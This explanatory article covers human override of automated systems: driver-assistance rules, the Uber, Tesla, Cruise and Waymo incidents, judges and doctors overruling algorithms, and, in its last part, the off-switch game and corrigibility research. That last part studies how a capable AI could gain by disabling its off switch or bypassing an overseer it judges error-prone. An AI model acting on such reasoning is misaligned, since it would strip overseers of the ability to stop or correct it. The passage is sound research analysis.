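Intelligent speed assistance reads speed limits from road signs or a digital map and reacts when the driver exceeds them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* made it compulsory for new models from July 2022 and for every new car from July 2024. Manufacturers can choose a warning sound, a vibration, an accelerator pedal that pushes back, or a control that cuts engine power to hold the car to the limit. None of these may prevent the driver from going faster. The driver can override the engine power control by pressing the accelerator harder, according to *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC).

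The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) gives the reasons for this freedom. Signs may be missing, vandalised, badly placed or hidden by bad weather, and some limits depend on rules that no sign displays. The system therefore only has to work on a best-effort basis, and the driver remains responsible for obeying the law. If a car's camera applied an exit road's 50 km/h sign to the motorway, a limit the driver could not override would slow the car in fast traffic.

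Pressing the accelerator overrides one intervention, while switching the system off lasts for the rest of the journey. ETSC wanted the off switch to require several actions, so that drivers would notice the difference. EU law requires several actions to switch off emergency braking, but not to switch off speed assistance.

| System | What the driver may do |
|---|---|
| Speed assistance | Override it, or switch all or part of it off until the next start |
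| Emergency braking | Override it, or switch it off by a sequence of actions until the next start |
| Drowsiness monitor | Silence the warnings, if the manufacturer allows it, but not switch off the monitor |
| Crash data recorder | Nothing |

Cars must also warn distracted drivers. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2590* (2023), this requirement has applied to new models since July 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn a driver who has looked down, for example at a phone, for about three and a half seconds. These warnings also return to their normal setting each time the driver starts the car. In March 2026 a United Nations forum adopted a regulation, based on the EU rules, that countries outside the EU can apply.

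### How many drivers switch them off

Surveys suggest that drivers switch off some assistance systems more often than others. FIA Region I, part of the international motoring federation, reports on a survey of over 13,500 members of European motoring clubs in its *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026). About a third actively turned off lane-keeping assistance, and nearly another third did not use it. Only 12.8% switched off adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Drivers found cruise control reliable and comfortable, whereas many considered lane keeping less reliable.

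ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) summarises a German Road Safety Council survey of more than 500 German truck drivers. Lane keeping was again the least popular system, with 56% turning it off, compared with 16% for speed assistance and 5% for emergency braking. More than half of the drivers found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying, and about a third had not been briefed on how to use the systems.

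The harm done by switching these systems off is harder to estimate. *New IAG study* (Hines, 2026) reports that an Australian insurer found that 60% of drivers disable safety systems and estimated that leaving them on could have prevented 7,850 casualties. An estimate like this depends on the systems working as well for the people who switch them off as for everyone else, but those people may drive differently or have cars that give more false warnings.

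The benefit of leaving speed assistance on is clearer. *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 commercial fleets that used an active version, and most found that it meaningfully reduced speeding. These fleets had chosen to install it, partly to save money on fines and insurance, so a private owner who resents the system may not get the same result.

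Data from cars should provide better evidence. EU rules require manufacturers to report the share of driving done with speed assistance on and how often drivers exceed the limit it displays. The Commission plans to evaluate the whole regulation in 2027, according to ETSC (2026).

If a system comes back on at every start, a driver who switches it off in a moment of irritation doesn't disable it for good. But The Car Expert, a British consumer site, expects many drivers to switch off a noisy or inaccurate system as soon as they get in, even if they have to go through several menus each time. Awan (2026) reports that Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety centre, ran road tests and found gaps in how the approval process captures the performance of speed assistance, so an approved system may not work well on ordinary roads. From 2026 Euro NCAP, which awards safety ratings to new cars, is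 giving more weight to real-world performance, which may keep more systems switched on than a more awkward menu would.

### The truck driver who forgets

Emergency braking acts when the driver has not reacted. Seiniger (2021), in *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems (AEBS) for Heavy Vehicles*, explains that the brakes typically come on one or two seconds before the calculated crash, and that drivers can always override the braking because the calculation may be wrong.

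On the motorway, a truck's braking assistant sometimes brakes when it shouldn't. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes cars that join from a slip road and cut in close to a truck, triggering braking that the driver does not want. Some drivers switch the assistant off beforehand and then forget to switch it back on. It comes back on when the truck is next started, but a long-distance driver may not stop for hours.

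Forgetting to turn the assistant back on can account for most of the time a truck is unprotected. Suppose, using invented figures, that a driver needs the assistant off for one minute, but one time in ten forgets to restore it and drives for another four hours. Each use of the switch then leaves the truck unprotected for an average of about 25 minutes, 24 of which come from forgetting.

Herrmann proposes a button that interrupts the assistant for a preset time. The assistant keeps running in the background and notifies the driver when it resumes. Herrmann calls this an *intervention*, a temporary change that ends by itself. A shutdown lasts until somebody reverses it, and a reconfiguration is permanent. If drivers press the button at every slip road, the manufacturer should change the system, for example by using location data to suppress the assistant's braking there and clearly warning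 the driver that it is off.

On the figures above, a timer would cut the average from 25 minutes to one. Like bypasses during repairs in chemical plants, that minute may still be riskier than most, because slip roads are where other vehicles pull in front of the truck. Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind, so there is little evidence on how well it would work.

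Germany is stricter. An ordinance in the records of the Bundestag, the German parliament, bans drivers of vehicles over 3.5 tonnes from switching off emergency braking above 30 km/h. The *Bußgeldkatalog* (2025), a guide to traffic fines from Hesse's economics ministry, now has an entry on these systems. When the upper house debated the ban in July 2024, Saxony-Anhalt's interior ministry cited a truck that had driven into an accident site on the A9 motorway, apparently without braking, and killed a tow-truck driver (*Innenministerin zum Abschaltverbot von Notbremsassistenten für LKW und Busse im Bundesrat*, 2024). Such a crash could happen because the assistant was switched off or because it failed to detect the obstacle.

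The ban forbids drivers to switch the system off, but they can still override a particular braking action. A fine, however, works only if somebody checks. In 2017 Germany had proposed a technical alternative at the United Nations, in which the system would switch itself back on above 30 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

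| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | System classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | System plans to steer around an unknown object |
| 1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible; one-second delay begins |
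| About 1 | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Delay ends; system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Operator starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software discarded an object's previous positions whenever it reclassified it. The software therefore kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

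Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required hard braking, the system delayed braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began, so she had to notice the danger herself and react within a second, less time than Boeing had allowed its pilots. If a crash was still unavoidable after the delay, the software would not brake hard to make the crash less severe.

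The delay probably made the impact much faster. The car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the delay began. If the brakes had immediately applied the system's maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car would have hit her at roughly 18 mph instead of 39. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the impact would have been faster than 18 mph, but still much slower than 39.

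Volvo's emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are roughly the best the factory system could have achieved. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

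That left the operator to watch the road, but she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road, and that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

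The NTSB also faulted Uber for expecting sustained attention without doing enough to ensure it. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB considered her distraction typical of complacency about automation. Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, which removed the person best placed to notice a colleague looking at a phone. A distraction warning like those now required in the EU would have sounded about two and a half seconds before impact. That could have given her enough time to brake, though she might not have responded correctly.

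After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking available while its own system was driving. It also changed the software to retain an object's history and to brake hard even when a collision was unavoidable.

### Tesla's recall

Uber's operator was a trained employee, but Tesla asks ordinary drivers to do much the same job. Its Autopilot steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises. For years the car monitored drivers mainly by detecting a hand on the steering wheel, which is a poor indicator of where they are looking.

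The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating in August 2021 after Teslas using driver assistance hit parked emergency vehicles. It found that the controls on Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, might not be enough to prevent misuse. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States. The remedy was an over-the-air software update that added more prominent alerts and extra checks, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

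NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024, after linking misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, nearly as long as in Tempe. The agency immediately opened another investigation into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars kept crashing. One of its concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and drivers could easily reverse it.

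In October 2025 NHTSA began examining Tesla's more advanced Full Self-Driving system after reports of cars running red lights and entering the wrong lane. Among other things, the agency looked at whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) reports that transport specialists ranked misuse of driver-assistance systems and distraction by in-car features as the biggest risks to road safety, ahead of mechanical faults.

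### The car that pulled over

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to take over, so when it cannot continue, it has to reach a *minimal risk condition*. SAE International, the engineering body whose levels of automation most of the industry uses, defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car may reach this condition by stopping in its lane or by moving out of traffic first. Which is safer depends on the road, what has gone wrong, and who is nearby.

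On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, which it was programmed to handle by pulling over. The robotaxi then moved off and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

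Staying stopped would have been safer than pulling over, which is sensible after a minor scrape because it clears the road for other drivers. An engineering review commissioned by Cruise concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been an impact and checked before driving on. The robotaxi's camera had recorded the woman's legs, but its software did not keep track of them.

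California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented their safety. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars so that they would stay where they were after collisions like this one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Cars that stop and stay stopped

A stopped car creates a different hazard when it blocks a street. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stalled in San Francisco's North Beach district, and the company blamed poor mobile reception caused by crowds at a music festival. A stationary car is unlikely to hit anyone, but it can block an ambulance or push other traffic into the oncoming lane. A car blocking a street is not in a safe state, because somebody has to come and move it.

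A larger failure followed on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and robotaxis belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped at junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

The cars were already designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo said they had crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But they sometimes sent a remote employee a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The power cut produced so many requests at once that some cars waited too long for an answer.

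Human confirmation works well when problems are rare and unrelated. Suppose, with invented figures, that 600 cars each send one request for help an hour and an employee can answer 180 requests an hour. Four employees are enough. If a power cut makes every car send ten requests an hour, the company needs 34 employees. With only four, more than 5,000 requests an hour go unanswered, and each may leave a car stopped in the road.

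Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This removes a human check, but the check had become dangerous. The company could instead keep many more employees on standby, though they would have little to do on most days and would struggle to stay attentive, as the operator in Tempe did.

Regulators can also limit where a car may need to stop. According to a summary by the legal research site Lexploria, the first international rules for automated lane keeping allowed it only at up to 60 km/h, on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. Under these limits, a car that stops in its lane is in slow traffic, and the driver can take over at any time. On a fast road, the same stop could cause a serious rear-end crash.

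Under a California law that took effect in July 2026, emergency services can send a robotaxi company an electronic message marking off an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes. A kill switch would instead leave the cars where they were, where they could block fire engines.

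## Judges and doctors who overrule a computer's advice

Many computer systems give advice but leave the decision to a judge, doctor or official, who can override the system by deciding otherwise. Research has found many overrides that drew on facts the software lacked, and many that replaced a good prediction with a worse one.

People who receive a computer's advice may follow it when it is wrong, which is called *automation bias*, or overrule it when it is right, which is called *algorithm aversion*. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides automation bias into errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice despite evidence against it. Earlier research reviewed in the paper links automation bias to complex tasks and time pressure, and algorithm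 aversion to having seen the system make mistakes.

### The outcome that nobody sees

Researchers often can't tell whether an override was right because they don't know what would have happened without it. If a judge detains a defendant whom the software recommended releasing, the defendant has no chance to skip court or commit a crime, so nobody learns whether the software was right.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way round this problem in a large city in the eastern United States, where bail judges decide who goes free before trial. By law, the judges may consider only the risk of "pretrial misconduct", which means missing a court date or being arrested again. The software adds up points for factors such as age and previous convictions, then recommends release or detention, but judges may override the recommendation for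 any reason.

A judge may override the software simply because they are more lenient than its designers. To separate leniency from skill, the study compares each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the software would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The software would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores, but the judge detained ten of those and released ten with higher scores instead. Court records show how the other 70 low-scoring defendants behaved, but not what the ten detained defendants would have done if released. If the judge had good reason to detain those ten, leaving them out would make the software look better than it is.

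The study fills this gap by relying on how the court assigns cases. Among defendants arrested at the same time and place, chance largely determines which judge hears the case, so the judges see similar people. If one judge releases everyone below a certain risk score, that judge's results show how the whole group behaves, including people whom stricter judges would have detained. Where no judge releases everyone, the researchers plot the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, then extend the trend line to a 100% release rate. They repeat this for a range of risk scores.

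### Most bail judges did worse than the software

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode the software in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the software would have done at the same release rate. On average, the overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked defendants for release at random, although that figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points.

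About 16% of the defendants whom the judges released committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been slightly lower, 14.7%, if the judges had released everyone. Total misconduct would still have risen, from about 13 to 15 cases per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free.

The other 10% of judges did better than the software. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and had similar experience, but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, none of which the software used. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

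These results are strong evidence of algorithm aversion, but the judges generally made up their minds before speaking to the defendant. They relied on a written report, which included some facts the software did not use, such as details of the charges and signs of mental illness. The hearing that followed usually lasted less than five minutes. Judges might do better if they questioned defendants properly.

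### Child-welfare staff and the faulty scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues used a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to study what people do when a computer's advice is wrong. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 based on the risk of later harm. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval to drop it.

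The fault made the tool read some records as zero, so it missed, for example, a family's earlier contact with the authorities. Most of the scores were close to correct, but some were far off. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the staff had seen and done.

The staff paid attention to the tool but did not follow it blindly. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards 71%. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed, compared with about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated cases that had been scored too low led the agency to offer services to the family, compared with 15% of the others.

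The staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that the tool labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. Some of those mislabelled cases may have warranted investigation for other reasons, but automation bias may also have played a part. Staff may also have preferred a needless visit to the risk of leaving a child in danger.

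The staff had two advantages over the bail judges. They could hear the call and look up the family's records themselves, so the fault in the tool did not affect their other sources of information. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and new recruits may not have that experience.

The two studies also measure different things. The bail study tests whether judges improve on software that is working normally, while the Allegheny study mostly tests whether staff notice when the software is broken, which is easier. People may therefore help protect against malfunctions even if their everyday overrides make decisions worse.

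### Doctors who dismiss drug alerts

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, for example because two drugs interact. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled results for drug-interaction alerts and found an override rate of about 80%.

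A high override rate doesn't prove that doctors are making mistakes. If only 10 of 100 alerts matter, a doctor who overrides the other 90 makes no mistakes, while one who overrides 90 at random will miss about 9 of the 10 that matter.

Researchers usually judge whether a doctor was right to override an alert by checking the patient's records against medical guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, between 29% and 100% of overrides were appropriate. Overrides of allergy alerts were mostly appropriate, often because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. For drug interaction alerts, the appropriate share ranged from 0% to 95%. The studies covered different alerts and hospitals and used different criteria, so an average would mean little.

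Reviewers can agree that an override was reasonable without knowing whether it harmed the patient. Only five of the 23 studies examined harm from the drugs, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm. O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, and again only five assessed clinical outcomes.

Doctors override some alerts out of habit, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) attributes this habit to false alarms. A doctor who dismisses an alert without reading it has not weighed its advice and rejected it, so the habit only looks like algorithm aversion.

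### Doctors and AI models

Newer systems can answer a medical question in full and cite their sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries used one. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. The questions had known answers, so the researchers could tell which changes were right.

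The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. They showed both kinds of bias. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they failed to take its advice 36% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the correct answer 35% of the time.

Much depended on whether the doctor thought that at least one cited source supported the AI's answer:

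| Situation | Source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor took the correct advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept the correct answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Doctors who found a citation convincing therefore showed less algorithm aversion and more automation bias. The numbers in the bottom row are small, and the citations did not necessarily cause the difference. Doctors who already found the AI's answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously.

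The AI answered 168 of 192 questions correctly (87.5%) in the part of the test where three doctors rated each question. The doctors' final accuracy across the whole test was lower, so they might have scored higher by always accepting the AI's answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises trials with similar results. In one, doctors with access to GPT-4 managed patients better than doctors without it, but not clearly better than GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but the combination was again not clearly better than the AI alone.

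These trials used written cases, whereas a doctor at the bedside can examine the patient. AI advice can also be systematically biased. In another experiment that *AI Consilium* describes, such advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and showing them visual explanations of the advice did not solve the problem.

### Oversight that protects the wrong people

Green (2021) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that such rules can make matters worse. Some restrict decisions made without any human involvement. Others require that officials be free to depart from the software's advice, or that they contribute to the decision in a "meaningful" way.

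Green objects first that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. The second objection, which follows from the first, is that including a human makes faulty or controversial software look safe enough to adopt and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility for the harm it causes. If a risk score is biased, for example, the agency can point out that a judge made the final decision.

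A judge may take the blame for a system they did not choose and could not realistically correct. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment.

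Blame can also shift from the human to the software. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright suggests that judges may have felt less exposed to blame for a bad outcome because they had followed official advice.

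Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval.

### The case for keeping a human

The best bail judges and the Allegheny staff used information that the software lacked or had misread, which is evidence against removing human discretion altogether. This is consistent with Green's complaint that policies take such skill for granted. A court could try to let only its best judges override the software, but Angelova and colleagues found that their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably.

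Another argument is that someone must answer for the decision. Accountability can make people more careful, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which it reduced automation bias. But pressure on the decision-maker can have little benefit. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed.

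People affected by a decision may also have a right to a human decision-maker, even if the human is less accurate. EU data protection law gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the result. The EU AI Act gives the right to disregard an AI system's output to the overseer, not to the person affected. A defendant who missed a court date because of illness may reasonably want to explain this to someone. But the right to a human decision-maker does little for defendants if the judge decides before they speak, as usually happened in the bail study.

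### Making overrides better

The design of an oversight task affects how well people do it. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in psychology and computer science to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses. The study recorded their experience and did not test which approach caught the most errors.

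Hospitals can reserve their firmest alerts for the worst dangers. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports that in one hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, ordinary warnings stopped 54%, and reminders stopped 1%. These figures don't measure how many patients benefited. Mandatory alerts need to be right almost every time, because a mistaken one can block a drug the patient needs.

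An agency could also test its staff before relying on them, by giving them practice cases with some deliberately wrong advice and measuring how often they catch the errors and how often they wrongly overrule correct advice. Showing staff false scores for real children would be unethical, but practice cases would provide some of the evidence that Green wants without putting anyone at risk. Staff may behave differently when they know the cases are invented, so the agency would still have to check their real decisions afterwards.

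## The off-switch game: when a machine has reason to let itself be stopped

The software behind a risk score cannot stop a judge from ignoring it, but a machine that acts in the world might find a way to resist being overridden. It would not need a survival instinct to try. The computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine sent for coffee fails if somebody switches it off on the way, so disabling the switch improves its chances of success, and the same is true of almost any other task. Researchers have therefore looked for goals that would lead a capable machine to leave its switch alone. When they write that a machine "prefers" something, they usually mean only that it reliably chooses it.

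### A choice between acting and waiting

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the problem to a single decision. A machine is considering a plan that has some value *U* to the human it works for. Its only goal is to do what is best for that human, but it is unsure what *U* is, because people cannot write down everything they want. The human can tell whether *U* is positive or negative. The machine has three options:

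- *Act* at once and bypass the human, which yields *U*.
- *Switch itself off*, which yields 0.
- *Wait* for the human, who either allows the plan, which yields *U*, or switches the machine off, which yields 0.

A human who always judges correctly will allow the plan when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative, so waiting yields max(*U*, 0), the larger of *U* and 0. The average of this value over everything the machine considers possible is written E[max(*U*, 0)]. A machine that doesn't wait has to make the same choice for all those possibilities, so it can expect at most the larger of E[*U*] and 0.

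Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, its average is at least E[*U*] and at least 0. Therefore E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0), and waiting is never the worse choice. Waiting is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*, because the human may then stop a harmful plan or allow a good one that the machine would have dropped.

The argument depends on the human's decision carrying information about *U*. If the switch went off at random, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options. The machine must also be uncertain about *U*. If it were sure, it would gain nothing by deferring to a perfect human and would expect to lose by deferring to a fallible one.

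### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, since the car knows what it should do and the toddler cannot tell when something is wrong.

Adult overseers make mistakes too. Suppose a plan is worth +10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, and the human makes the wrong decision in a share *e* of cases, for good and bad plans alike. If the machine estimates a 60% chance that the plan is good, acting at once has an average value of 6 − 8 = −2, so switching off, which is worth 0, is better. Waiting for the human to decide has an average value of 6(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 6 − 14*e*. This is positive if *e* is below about 0.43, so waiting is worthwhile even if the human does only slightly better than a coin toss.

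The result changes if the machine is more confident:

| Machine's estimate that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting is best if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | 0.43 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | 0.095 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | 0.02 |

A machine that is 95% confident in its action expects to do better by bypassing the switch than by deferring to a human who is right nine times in ten. Many overseers would not be accurate enough for such a machine to defer to them, judging by the bail judges whose overrides mostly made decisions worse.

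If the machine's confidence is justified, bypassing the human produces better results on average. But the machine decides whether to do so using its own estimates of *U* and *e*. A machine that is overconfident or underestimates its overseer will bypass the human in the cases where it most needs correcting.

In the original paper, the human's mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. This favours waiting, but acting can still have the higher expected payoff. Suppose the human wrongly stops 12% of good plans and lets through only 2% of bad ones. For the machine that is 95% confident, waiting yields about 8.34, compared with 8.5 from acting. The machine would bypass an overseer who catches 98% of the disasters, because needless stops would lower its expected payoff slightly more than preventing those disasters would raise it.

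Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if a machine's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is σ²*r* − |μ|*c*. The factor *r* measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow a plan rises with its value, and *c* is the chance that the human overrides the machine's best guess. The first term is the benefit from overrides tracking the plan's value, and the second is the expected loss if overrides came at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

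Designers cannot solve the problem simply by making the machine less certain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding more uncertainty gave it more reason to wait but made it worse at choosing plans, and the loss grew with the number of plans.

A machine may also overestimate how often people err. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that developers often train language models by making people pick the better of two answers. Someone who cannot compare the answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The machine treats this as unreliable judgment, which weakens its reason to wait. Benavoli and colleagues would let people answer that they cannot compare the two.

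There is also a more basic conflict between obedience and good results. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises work by Smitha Milli and others showing that when people give imperfect orders, a machine that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows the orders literally. To do so, the machine needs a good model of those preferences.

### When the two sides know different things

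In the basic game, the machine can learn about *U* only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to go ahead. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two more doubts. The machine might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain that the human's decision would reveal what people actually want.

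The human may also lack information that the machine has, as in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). An invented example shows why this matters even if the human reasons perfectly. The machine has privately tested its plan, the human may have seen a warning sign, and neither can tell the other. The four combinations of test result and warning sign are equally likely, and the table gives the plan's value in each.

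| | Human sees no warning | Human sees a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's test went well | +10 | +2 |
| Machine's test went badly | +4 | −20 |

If the machine always waits, the human stops the plan when there is a warning and allows it when there is none, because it is then worth 7 on average. The overall average is 3.5. If the machine instead acts at once after a good test and waits only after a bad one, the average rises to 4, because the human can no longer stop a plan that would have been worth +2.

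In this example, if the machine could report its test result, it could always wait and still get an average payoff of 4. But communication does not always solve the problem. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* finds that giving either side more information can make the machine wait more or less often. Designers may therefore have to accept a lower average payoff if they want people to keep the final decision. Benavoli and colleagues concede that differences between what people and machines believe undermine both the original game's guarantees and their own.

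### Corrigibility and indifference

In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues approached the problem without assuming that the machine is trying to learn what people want. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their four requirements for a *corrigible* machine. The machine should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

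Adding a stop button to a machine with an ordinary goal doesn't give it a reason to let itself be stopped. Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains why, using a machine that pursues one goal before someone presses the button and another afterwards. If the machine expects 8 points from its normal task and 5 from shutting down, it has a reason to prevent the press. If the numbers were reversed, it would have a reason to press the button itself.

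One proposed remedy adds a correcting term, here 3 points, so that shutting down is worth as much as carrying on. The machine then has no reason to prevent or cause a button press. But it also has no reason to spend effort repairing a broken button, although corrigibility requires it to make such repairs. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the most Soares and colleagues achieved was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

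### Learning from interruptions

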